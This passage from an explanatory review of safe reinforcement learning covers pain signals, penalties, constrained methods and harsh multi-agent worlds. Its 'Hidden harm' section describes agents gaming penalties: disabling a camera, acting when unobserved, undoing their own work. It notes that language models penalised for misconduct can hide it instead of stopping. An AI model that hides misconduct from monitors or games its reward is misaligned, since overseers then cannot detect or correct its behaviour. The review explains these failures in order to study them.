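| Soft Q-learning | one estimate, averages over next actions | far fewer collisions, but cautious and roundabout routes |
| softDMP | separate estimates, combined only when acting | fast early drop in collisions, efficient routes, but variable safety in the hardest maze |
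| klDMP | separate estimates that also influence each other during learning | steadier safety and competitive routes, but slower early learning |

DQN is the standard deep-learning version of Q-learning, and its poor safety record is consistent with the cliff-walk result. Soft Q-learning's low collision rate is harder to reconcile with the argument for MaxPain, because soft Q-learning has no separate estimate of punishment. It averages over next actions, so it takes possible mistakes into account much as Sarsa does. MaxPain's separate estimates seem mainly to have produced shorter routes with a similar degree of caution.

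The new method, klDMP, pulls the policy for reaching the goal and the policy for avoiding pain towards each other. A stronger pull produces more conservative driving. In an earlier grid-world test, the pull initially led the agent to take risky shortcuts, because the goal-seeking policy became overconfident and suppressed the spread of punishment estimates. Mixing 30 to 60 per cent random choice into each policy's influence on the other gave a better balance. Wang and Uchibe tuned klDMP for the robot tests but took the other methods' settings from earlier work, which may account for some of klDMP's advantage.

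Separate estimates also let a designer change how much weight the agent gives to pain without changing the penalty. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes grid worlds with a reward of 1 for the goal and a pain of 0.1 for some squares, with γ = 0.99. For an ordinary Q-learner, one painful square reduces the discounted return roughly as much as a ten-step delay in reaching the goal, so a longer detour to avoid that square is not worthwhile. The study compares this fixed trade-off with an algorithm whose weighting parameter is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or changes with uncertainty.

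### Pain signals in a robot arm

Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter tested another alternative to penalties, in which the agent senses potential damage but loses no reward for it. Their simulated arm, modelled on the NAO humanoid robot's, has a shoulder and an elbow. It must bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target in at most ten steps, and it risks damage when either joint is in the outer tenth of its range.

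With punishment, the reward falls when a joint enters this zone. With pain inputs, the neural network receives two extra signals that show how close each joint is to its upper or lower limit, but the reward depends only on reaching the target. The network already receives the joint angles, so the pain inputs add no new information and only make the dangerous angles easier to recognise.

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tried four ways of calculating each signal. The binary signal appears only when a joint is exactly at its limit. The linear signal rises from zero at the edge of the zone to its maximum at the limit. The abrupt curve starts at about 61 per cent of the maximum and the smooth curve at about 95 per cent, so the smooth curve gives nearly the full signal throughout the zone. The damage score adds up the pain signals from both joints, to a maximum of 20 per attempt. Lower is better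 in every column, and the figures for the training period are cumulative.

| Training | Error after (mm) | Error during (m) | Damage after | Damage during | Steps after | Steps during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 | 1.17 | 3.9 | 95 | 8.4 | 175 |
| Punishment, binary | 36 | 1.43 | 3.2 | 91 | 8.5 | 179 |
| Punishment, linear | 33 | 1.35 | 4.2 | 119 | 8.5 | 179 |
| Punishment, abrupt | 36 | 1.69 | 4.9 | 143 | 8.6 | 181 |
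| Punishment, smooth | 24 | 1.99 | 1.7 | 136 | 8.2 | 184 |
| Pain input, binary | 48 | 1.49 | 4.1 | 97 | 8.6 | 179 |
| Pain input, linear | 33 | 1.23 | 4.3 | 103 | 8.5 | 176 |
| Pain input, abrupt | 27 | 1.15 | 3.1 | 92 | 8.1 | 173 |
| Pain input, smooth | 32 | 1.12 | 3.6 | 88 | 8.5 | 175 |

After learning, the arm trained with smooth punishment avoided the danger zone best, with less than half the damage score of the arm trained on reward alone. But it also learned most slowly and accumulated much more potential damage during training. The arms trained with linear and abrupt punishments ended with slightly higher damage scores than the reward-only arm. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found no statistically significant differences from the reward-only arm after learning, so the final scores are weaker evidence than the training scores.

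During training, every form of punishment slowed the arm's learning, and three of the four increased potential damage, probably because an arm that learns slowly spends more time flailing near its limits. The abrupt and smooth pain inputs sped up learning and reduced potential damage. These arms were not rewarded for protecting their joints, so their damage scores probably fell because they learned to reach the target sooner.

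Combining punishment with pain inputs was mostly unhelpful. Compared with pain inputs alone, it increased the arm's error during learning by 21 per cent with the abrupt curve and 71 per cent with the smooth one. The researchers attribute this to the single reward number, which mixes success at the task with danger to the joints. Their learning algorithm may also have made punishment less useful. It learns movements only from better-than-expected outcomes, so a penalty can make other movements look better by comparison but cannot directly push the arm away from a bad one.

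An earlier study of reaching found that punishment made learning faster. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that this result was lucky, because the study trained and tested on only one starting position and one target at a time and did not tune its settings systematically. They chose their own settings for final accuracy, not for learning speed or safety, so a designer who cared most about avoiding damage might get better results from punishment.

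### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Agents can also learn to avoid danger when the penalty for it is missing or reversed. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed recordings of other agents' behaviour, but replaced the true rewards with their negatives, zeros, or random numbers between 0 and 1. Agents trained on recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, often outperformed both the recorded behaviour and agents that copied it. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

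An offline agent cannot try an action to check whether it has overestimated the return. Many offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which lowers the estimated return of any action that leads outside the recordings.

In Li and colleagues' grid-world example, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, every reward is zero, and the algorithm counts each unknown step as −1. A recording that ends in lava at step 20 leaves 80 unknown steps, so its total is −80. A recording that reaches the key has no unknown steps and a total of 0, so the agent heads for the key.

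The agent still avoids the lava when the rewards are reversed. If touching lava gives +1 and touching the key gives −1, the totals are −79 for the lava and −1 for the key. The agent stays out of the lava because it is penalised for leaving familiar territory, and that penalty coincides with the danger only because somebody stopped the recordings there.

It therefore matters how the data record a death. The earlier examples counted everything after death as zero reward. When Li and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on wrong rewards, they removed the transitions that ended episodes. The agent then had no data on what follows a fall, and pessimism about unknown outcomes made falling unattractive.

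Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded behaviour. This produces good behaviour only if the data have what they call a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the recordings and score well on a wrong reward also score well on the true one. Recordings of an expert have this bias because staying close to them means acting like the expert. Recordings in which longer episodes are better also have it, such as those of robots whose episodes end when they fall.

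Their experiments with about 16,000 trained agents and five algorithms show where the effect fails. Algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally did well with wrong rewards when longer recordings were better. CQL, another popular algorithm, failed almost completely on the walker. In a running task called HalfCheetah, every recording lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

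Agents trained on more varied recordings depended more on a correct reward. When several different policies had produced the data, an agent could behave in many ways, including bad ones, while staying within what was recorded, and wrong rewards usually led to worse results than correct ones. A designer who can't specify a good penalty may therefore do better with a narrow set of safe recordings than with a broad one, but the narrow set keeps the agent safe by limiting how varied its behaviour can be.

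A robot-arm test with 15 tasks produced similar results. Each dataset contained 10 clean demonstrations and 100 disturbed by random noise. The two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat copying even with wrong rewards. With random or reversed rewards, failed attempts often had much higher recorded returns than successes because they lasted longer, so agents would often have earned more of these rewards by failing.

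Li and colleagues also deleted every unsafe transition from a set of safety benchmarks and trained the same algorithms on the remaining data. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task and generally stayed safe, except in tasks that involved moving in circles. These results are preliminary. The method also needs somebody to identify the unsafe transitions, so harm must be detected when preparing the data rather than when assigning rewards. If the recorded data is biased towards bad behaviour, even the correct reward can fail to produce good behaviour.

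### Dangers an agent has never met

With an ordinary penalty, an agent usually has to suffer the harm before it can learn to avoid it. Seymour gives the example of a child touching a hot stove. The reflex limits the burn, but the main benefit of pain is that the child avoids the stove afterwards. In the cliff walk, an agent that keeps its estimates in a table cannot apply what it learns at one square to its neighbours, so it may have to step off each of the ten edge squares before it learns that all of them are dangerous.

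Wang and Uchibe distinguish their approach, which learns from failures, from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent them. Learning from failures suits a simulated robot that can hit a wall thousands of times, but it is poorly suited to situations where even one failure would be unacceptable.

A further problem is that an agent that successfully avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it. Wang and Uchibe saw this affect their punishment estimates, so they stored experiences in two separate memories. Their rule compares how likely the pain-seeking and goal-seeking policies are to take an action. If the pain-seeking probability is 0.6 and the goal-seeking probability is 0.2, the pain-seeking share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. Experiences with a high share go into the memory for punishment. In a three-room grid world, this produced clearer punishment estimates without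 harming the reward estimates. Because the method only preserves past examples, it does not help with dangers the agent has never met.

### Hidden harm and harmful substitutes

A designer can penalise only the harm they can detect. For the forager at the flower bed, the short cut was worth 0.81 and the detour 0.66, so a penalty worth 0.18 after discounting was enough to make it take the detour. If the penalty applied only when a camera detected the trampling, and the camera detected it less than about 85 per cent of the time, the expected penalty would be too small and the forager would go back to trampling the flowers. If the forager could tell when the camera was off, it could trample the flowers at those times whatever the size of the penalty.

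The forager might also learn to cover the lens. If that takes one extra step, it reaches the berry on the fourth step instead of the third, for a value of 0.73. This is still higher than the value of the detour, so under the penalty the forager learns to disable the camera. Similarly, if a path through a bed of rare seedlings also reaches the berry on the fourth step and is not penalised, it has the same value, and the forager learns to trample the seedlings instead of the flowers.

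The robot arm's binary punishment has a similar gap, because an arm that holds its joint one degree short of the limit is never punished, however much strain this causes. In other experiments, agents found undesirable ways to avoid a penalty. The agents in MysteryPath stopped falling by standing still, those in the four-door task took the nearest door to escape the step penalty, and language models penalised for long wrong answers could end up producing very short reasoning. Language models penalised for detected misconduct can reduce the penalty either by behaving better or by making the misconduct harder to detect.

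A designer could penalise any change to the world instead of listing every plant the forager must not trample, but this can give the forager a reason to stop other foragers from picking berries. If the penalty measures the difference from the world's starting state, it also counts changes the forager didn't cause, so every berry the others take adds to the forager's penalty.

The designer could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the forager had done nothing. This removes the incentive to interfere with the others but can give the forager a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the forager earns a reward for saving a bush from a fire. The bush would have burned without the forager, so the living bush counts as a change. Once the forager has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by burning the bush down.

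## How large should a penalty be, and when is a limit better?

A designer who penalises trampled flowers has to decide how many berries a flower is worth. Most penalty schemes combine reward and harm into one score, which the agent maximises:

score = return − w × harm

The weight w sets how much reward offsets one unit of harm. If w is too low, the agent causes harm to gain reward, and if it is too high, the agent avoids harm by doing nothing.

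### Three choices and one weight

Suppose the forager can walk through the flower bed, take a detour that clips its edge, or stay at home.

| Choice | Return | Flowers trampled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bed | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4w |
| Detour | 8 | 1 | 8 − w |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When w is below 2/3, the forager walks through the bed, because two extra berries outweigh three extra flowers. When w is between 2/3 and 8, it takes the detour. Above 8, the penalty for one flower is greater than the value of the whole trip, so the forager stays at home.

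The designer has plenty of room for error here only because the detour is nearly as good as the short route. If the detour returned 4 berries and trampled 2 flowers, no weight would make it the best choice. The forager would walk through the bed at any weight below 2.5 and stay at home at any weight above it, so a small change around 2.5 would switch it from one to the other.

### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

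In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) varied the penalty's weight in a much richer world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid adding and removing live cells. Its task is to make patterns in marked squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, and disturbing them does not affect the agent's reward. Some levels also contain yellow cells that keep growing at random.

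During training, the agent lost w for every cell that differed from its starting state and regained it if it restored the cell. Changes to the agent's own position and its goals didn't count. The test measured harm differently, by comparing the green patterns with what they would have become if the agent had done nothing. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of the task the agent completed and the second is the damage to green patterns, as a share of the maximum.

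| Penalty per cell | Making, static world | Removing, static world | Making, random growth | Removing, random growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | – | – |

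In the static worlds, a penalty of 1 was a reasonable compromise. It cut damage by 40 per cent when the agent was making patterns and by 30 per cent when it was removing them, and the agent completed only slightly less of its task. A penalty of 1.5 reduced damage further but made the agent much worse at its task. Each row comes from a single trained agent per task, so the small differences between penalties of 1.5 and 2.0 mean little.

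In the worlds with random growth, a penalty of 1.5 almost stopped the agent from working. The penalty also counted the yellow growth, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying new cells, like the forager that stops others from picking berries. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, while the damage to green ones fell only from 0.28 to 0.23.

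In a third task, navigation, the agent only had to reach the exit. Without a penalty, it succeeded in 64 per cent of levels. A penalty of 0.1 lowered this to 6.7 per cent and a penalty of 0.2 to 3.4 per cent, a drop much like the one in MysteryPath. Average damage rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75, so the agent did not become safer either.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes later sweeps that tried more penalty weights on the levels with random growth. In the removal task, the exact weight hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35. Performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell to nearly zero only after that drop, so no weight made the agent both useful and safe. In the pattern-making task, every agent had a negative combined score, which is worse than doing nothing. That score is 75 times the reward, plus a small bonus for speed,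 minus 200 times the side effects, so it also depends on how someone chose to weight side effects. In the navigation task, no agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow growth, which soon recovers, instead of the green patterns, which do not.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) changed what the penalty measures. Their agent first learns how well it could pursue an arbitrary extra goal from each situation. It then loses reward whenever an action changes that ability, compared with doing nothing for a step. Destroying a pattern usually changes what the agent could achieve later, while an easily reversed move hardly does.

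In pattern-making with random growth, this agent earned 111 per cent of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects, while an agent penalised for changed cells usually earned nothing. In a static removal task, however, the new penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty did much better. The standard setting gradually raised the new penalty's weight to 0.1 during training. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

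### Scaling penalties for a network defender

*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) studies agents trained to defend a simulated company network. The original reward scheme has only penalties. The defender loses between 0.1 and 1 points when an intruder takes control of a machine, 1 point when it restores a machine (because this interrupts users), and 10 points when the intruder disrupts a critical server.

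Bates and colleagues trained 15 agents per scheme against each of two scripted intruders. One intruder starts with the network's layout and goes almost straight to the server, while the other explores each part of the network first. The researchers scored every agent on the original penalties, whichever penalties it had trained on. These are average scores over 100 steps, and closer to zero is better.

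| Training scheme | Possible rewards | Direct intruder | Exploring intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, −0.1, −1, −10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Divided by ten | 0, −0.01, −0.1, −1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Multiplied by ten | 0, −1, −10, −100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Scaled unevenly | 0, −0.1, −10, −100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Small positive reward | +0.1, −0.1, −1, −10 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Large positive reward | +1, −0.1, −1, −10 | −15.8 | −17.2 |

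Dividing every penalty by ten cannot change which policy is best, so the score of −43.7 must come from a failure to learn. Bates and colleagues attribute the slow learning under this scheme to penalties too small and rare to provide a useful signal. Larger penalties sped up early learning against the direct intruder but did not improve the final result.

Of the three schemes, only the uneven one also changes what the defender should do. The penalty for restoring a machine is originally ten times the smallest penalty, but under the uneven scheme it is a hundred times the smallest. The defender therefore has less reason to restore minor machines, which may explain part of its poor score against the exploring intruder. No change of scale made a significant difference against the direct intruder, so a designer who tested only that case would wrongly conclude that penalty size does not matter.

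The last two schemes gave the defender a positive reward for every step where the reward would otherwise have been zero. The gains against the direct intruder were not statistically significant. Against the exploring intruder, the small reward made no difference and the large one made the defender perform slightly worse. The defender did not game the reward, for instance by avoiding scans that might reveal an intruder. In this task, penalties alone therefore worked about as well as penalties combined with rewards, provided the penalties were large enough for the defender to learn from.

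### The smallest penalty that guarantees caution

If a danger ends the episode, a designer can calculate a large enough penalty instead of searching for one. Suppose a pit is one move to the left of the agent, the goal is two moves to the right, and each move carries a penalty of 1. If the move into the pit also carries a penalty of 1, the agent loses 1 by jumping in and 2 by walking to the goal, so it jumps. If the penalty for falling in is above 2, the agent walks to the goal instead.

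Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, extend this calculation to worlds where actions have uncertain results. Their formula uses the diameter D, the longest time the agent can be expected to take to finish under any policy that does finish, and the controllability C, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. They call the result the Minmax penalty:

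penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

The numerator is the most an agent could gain elsewhere by taking a risk. Dividing by C makes the penalty large enough to outweigh that gain even if caution only slightly improves the odds. In the example, the rewards range from −1 to 0 (the reward after the episode ends), D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty is 2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy makes disaster as unlikely as possible, whatever the other rewards are within their range.

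They also claim that every smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. Suppose the agent's first move goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. C is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and D is 1.75, so the formula gives 3.5. But trying to go right loses an average of 0.75 × 2 plus a quarter of the penalty, and trying to go left loses 0.25 × 2 plus three quarters of it, so any penalty above 2 makes right the better choice. In the researchers' tests on a similar chain of states, a penalty that left out D was sometimes enough too. The formula is better understood as a safe upper estimate.

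D and C are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from what the agent has learned. It records the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state and uses the gap between them as the penalty each time the agent enters an unsafe state. Experiments in a grid world with lava compared this method with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The learned penalty also grew when the agent was made to slip more often.

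If rewards are discounted, the delay before the harm matters as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a bound for an agent that receives a penalty of C at every step after a disaster, forever:

C > (highest reward − lowest reward) / γᴴ − highest reward

Here C is the penalty, not controllability, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the disaster. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty per step must be above about 0.11 if disaster follows after one step, and above about 7.2 if it can take 20 steps.

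### Setting a limit instead

Constrained reinforcement learning removes harm from the reward and gives it a limit, d:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected harm ≤ d

The most common way to solve this problem still uses the penalised score, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. The weight is then called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

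new λ = λ + step size × (harm − d), or 0 if the result would be negative

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "a learned price of constraint violation".

In this example, the forager has its original three choices, the limit is two flowers per trip, the step size is 0.2, and the multiplier starts at zero.

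| Update | λ before | Score through the bed | Score for the detour | Flowers trampled | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

After two trips through the bed, the penalty per flower is high enough to make the forager take the detour. The detour is below the limit, so the penalty falls. At 0.6, going through the bed is slightly better, and the forager returns to it. It then repeats a cycle of one trip through the bed and two detours, which averages exactly two flowers per trip. With a limit of one flower, the penalty would rise to 1.2 and stay there, and the forager would take the detour every time.

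A limit also stops influencing the agent once the agent is safely below it. If the designer allowed five flowers, the multiplier would stay at zero and the forager would behave as if flowers did not matter. A fixed penalty would still apply to every flower. In principle, a limit therefore leaves an agent more freedom to vary its behaviour within it. The SafeLife and cyber-defence experiments cannot confirm this because they measured performance and harm, not variety.

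### Constrained methods from Safety Gym to 2026

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The software records harm separately from reward. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, popularised PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the multiplier described above.

Its main weakness is that the multiplier tends to overshoot and oscillate, so agents repeatedly break the limit during training, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The standard update reacts late because it adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current violation and another for how fast the harm is changing, much as a good thermostat turns the heating down before the room reaches the right temperature. The new method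 set a record on Safety Gym at the time.

The problem persists in recent work. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found PPO-Lagrangian sensitive to the multiplier's step size, though new methods such as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) still build on it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Stooke and colleagues' version depends heavily on careful tuning. Its own controller estimates the disturbances caused by the changing policy and corrects for them. It also starts with a limit equal to the agent's current level of harm and tightens it smoothly, because demanding full safety from an untrained agent causes abrupt swings. In the best cases, it reduced the rate of violations by 74 per cent and their size by 89 per cent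 compared with earlier methods, but the gradual limit deliberately allows some harm early in training.

Adjusting the multiplier can still be better than fixing it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed multipliers on a simulated drone that learned from recorded data to fly in a circle. At one limit, the harm was 18.2, 16.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 times what the limit allowed. The first three multipliers were too small to keep harm within the limit, and the two larger ones gave up reward for more safety than the task required. The adaptive method ended at 0.23 times the limit, with a better balance of reward and harm.

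A penalty weight that works in one environment also does not reliably work in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in several environments and had to choose a separate maximum for each. In a simulated car task, even 0.3 reduced the return by more than the paper's rule allowed.

However, a penalty sometimes prevents more harm than a constraint. Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified a Safety Gym task so that any collision ended the episode, and compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods, both with a limit of zero. The penalised agent crashed far less often than the constrained agents, whose crash rate stayed relatively high, but it earned a somewhat lower return. The test suited this penalty, which works only for dangers that end the episode. An agent could crash at most once per episode,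 so the harm that drives the multiplier never exceeded 1.

### The case for limits, and the replies

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement must be met. Its evidence comes mostly from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples instead of by acting in an environment, but the argument applies to agents too.

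They first point out that the right weight may not exist. In their example, a program chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. A program that instead minimises cos x + c × sin x, where c is the penalty weight, never finds that answer. It picks 90 degrees if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees if c is above 1, which is needlessly cautious. For the same reason, no weight selects the forager's poorer detour.

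The objection is a little different for agents, because an agent can mix its choices at random. With the poorer detour and a limit of two flowers, the forager could walk through the bed on half its trips and stay at home on the other half. It would average 5 berries and two flowers, which beats the detour's 4 berries. A limit on expected harm therefore doesn't select the detour either, so the designer would have to limit the harm on each trip.

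Even when a good penalty weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. Fourteen left the average near 50 per cent, and six pushed it to 75 or higher. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. The classifier trained with the multiplier reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 for the penalised classifier that came closest to the target while meeting the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the result shows how hard penalties can be to tune but doesn't establish a limit on what they can achieve.

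They also argue that a limit makes accountability easier. Anyone can check whether a forager tramples more than two flowers per trip, and raising the limit to three is a visible decision. Lowering the penalty w from 0.7 to 0.6 has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning.

Somebody still has to choose the limit, though it is at least in units people understand. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more natural when there is no clear threshold, or when the designer merely prefers less of something. A limit also can't fix a bad measure of harm. If SafeLife's designers had limited the number of changed cells instead of penalising them, the yellow growth would still have counted against the agent.

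A more practical objection is that multiplier methods can oscillate. In the angle example, the simplest one never settles on 30 degrees. It needs a damped update, which adds settings to tune, so some of the trial and error returns. Ramirez and colleagues reply that with a wrong step size, training still solves the right problem, only badly, while with a wrong weight it solves a different problem. That is fair if training eventually settles, but it helps little when a robot can break things while it learns.

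The most serious objection to a limit is that it applies only to average harm. A limit of two trampled flowers per trip permits a forager to trample none on 99 trips and 200 on the hundredth. A fixed penalty on expected harm also ignores how harm is spread across trips, so this is no reason to go back to one. Setting the limit to zero would rule out the bad trip, but then the multiplier can never fall, so every accident during training raises it permanently. If some harm is unavoidable, it keeps rising until the agent does as little as possible. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets a limit for each state and trains a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each. This makes oscillation worse unless the update is stabilised, and the network can wrongly penalise safe states because they are close to dangerous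 ones.

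## Does a world that is hard to survive in produce more varied behaviour?

Unlike a penalty, which changes how an agent scores its choices, hunger and crowding change which choices can keep it alive. The boldest claim for harsh worlds is that this forces agents to find new ways of living. Several simulations with food, rivals or a survival test have produced varied behaviour. But these simulations often combine danger, shortage, competition and selection, which do not all have the same effect.

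### Four foragers and two patches

Crowding can lead foragers to live in different ways. Suppose a rich patch of bushes yields 12 berries a day, a poor patch yields 4, and foragers on the same patch share its berries equally. A single forager would live on the rich patch. If four foragers live there, each gets 3 berries, so one of them does better by moving to the poor patch and eating 4. The three that stay then also get 4 each, and nobody gains by moving again.

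Now suppose each forager needs 5 berries a day to survive. The rich patch can feed only two foragers, at 6 berries each, and nobody can live on the poor patch any more, so the survivors all live in the same way.

Competition makes a popular choice less rewarding, so unpopular choices become worth trying. A survival requirement rules out every choice that yields too little. A harsh world usually has both, so its effect on variety depends on which is stronger.

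### Crowds in Neural MMO

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, in which up to 128 agents share a map of grass, forest, water, stone and lava. Each agent starts with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per step. An agent that runs out of either loses one of its 10 health points per step, or two if it runs out of both, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps. Agents also die if they touch lava.

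Water never runs out, but food does. A forest square gives 5 units of food, then stays bare until it regrows. It has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth takes 40 steps on average and a square supplies at most an eighth of what an agent eats. Suarez and colleagues call survival trivial for a lone agent, but 128 agents need more than 1,000 forest squares and have to compete for them. Agents can also attack one another, and each point of damage transfers a unit of food and a unit of water to the attacker.

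Neural MMO's only reward is 1 for each step an agent stays alive. Its agents face a hazard, scarcity and survival pressure, but any variety in their behaviour arises without penalties.

Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents alive at once and, separately, the number of populations. Agents in the same population share a neural network, while different populations learn separately. On a fixed map, agents covered more ground when there were more of them. They conclude that agents learn to explore only because other agents give them a reason to, though some of the extra coverage may be due to more agents leaving tracks. When the maps varied at random, the effect was much less clear, and populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored adequately.

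Training runs with more agents did produce more capable ones. In tournaments that mixed agents from different runs, those from larger runs always survived longer. However, larger runs also had more populations, one for every 16 agents, so the tournaments cannot show whether more rivals or more populations made the difference. The tournaments also measured the agents' skill rather than how varied their behaviour was.

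The number of populations had a more direct effect on variety. A single population tended to follow one deep path into the map, whereas eight populations spread out along many shallower paths and occupied different territories. The rules for food, water and lava stayed the same, but more networks could learn different habits, so each population had rivals to avoid and could settle elsewhere.

This evidence is maps of where agents went, with no numerical measure of variety. Living in different places is also a modest kind of variety, since two populations may behave identically in separate territories. The separation was clearest when meeting other agents was a disadvantage, and the maps were noisier when agents had mixed incentives to fight.

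Suarez and colleagues say that populations tend to separate if the environment is large and rich enough in resources, which fits the foragers with high food needs. They compare this with nature, where jungles support more kinds of life than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountain peaks. They call competition a "curriculum magnifier", meaning that it can amplify the opportunities a world offers but cannot replace them.

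Later versions of Neural MMO give agents more ways to make a living, whether or not survival becomes harder. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) includes professions, equipment and trade, and its agents score points by completing tasks. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a global market and three combat styles that interact like rock, paper and scissors.

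By comparison, Fanti's fighting arena contains little besides a weapon, healing items and movable boxes. Despite the arena's lethal zone and penalties for dying, the experiments produced only some simple strategies, and Fanti says the goal of interesting emergent behaviour was only partially achieved.

### Populations that grow with success

In Neural MMO, the experimenters set how many agents share a world. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) makes that number depend on the agents' success. It divides the agents into species, each with its own neural network, and spreads them over islands that run separate copies of the same game. After every episode, each species shifts its members towards the islands where they earned the most reward. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grew with income in much the same way.

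If μ(i) is the share of a species on island i and φ(i) is its average return there, the species adjusts its shares to increase

Σ μ(i) × [φ(i) − η ln μ(i)]

The first part favours successful islands. The second is an entropy bonus of weight η, which keeps some members on less successful ones. If returns stayed fixed and η were 1.5, an island with a return 3 points higher than another's would end up with about 7.4 times as many members. But crowding can lower the returns on that island, so its inhabitants have to find something new to do to maintain their returns.

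The first test was a game called Clamity. Each agent is a clam larva on a grid of 36 by 60 squares and can swim until it chooses to settle, which is permanent. The clam's shell then grows, and the clam earns a reward at each step in proportion to its size. Richer feeding patches lie more than ten steps away, beyond what the larva can see at the start.

An episode lasts 250 steps. A larva loses feeding time for every step it swims without finding a patch, so under ordinary training it learns to settle immediately. Agents trained alone never learned to find the patches. Agents given a curiosity bonus for observations they failed to predict occasionally found the patches but did not learn to go to them consistently.

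Crowding in Clamity pushes larvae to explore by removing the reward for settling immediately. All larvae start close together, and clams whose shells touch get no reward, so the larvae learn to swim apart. When there are enough of them, some eventually reach the feeding patches. Agents trained this way swam straight to a patch even when tested alone. In MysteryPath, the equivalent of settling immediately was staying on safe squares, and penalised agents did this because they incurred no penalty there.

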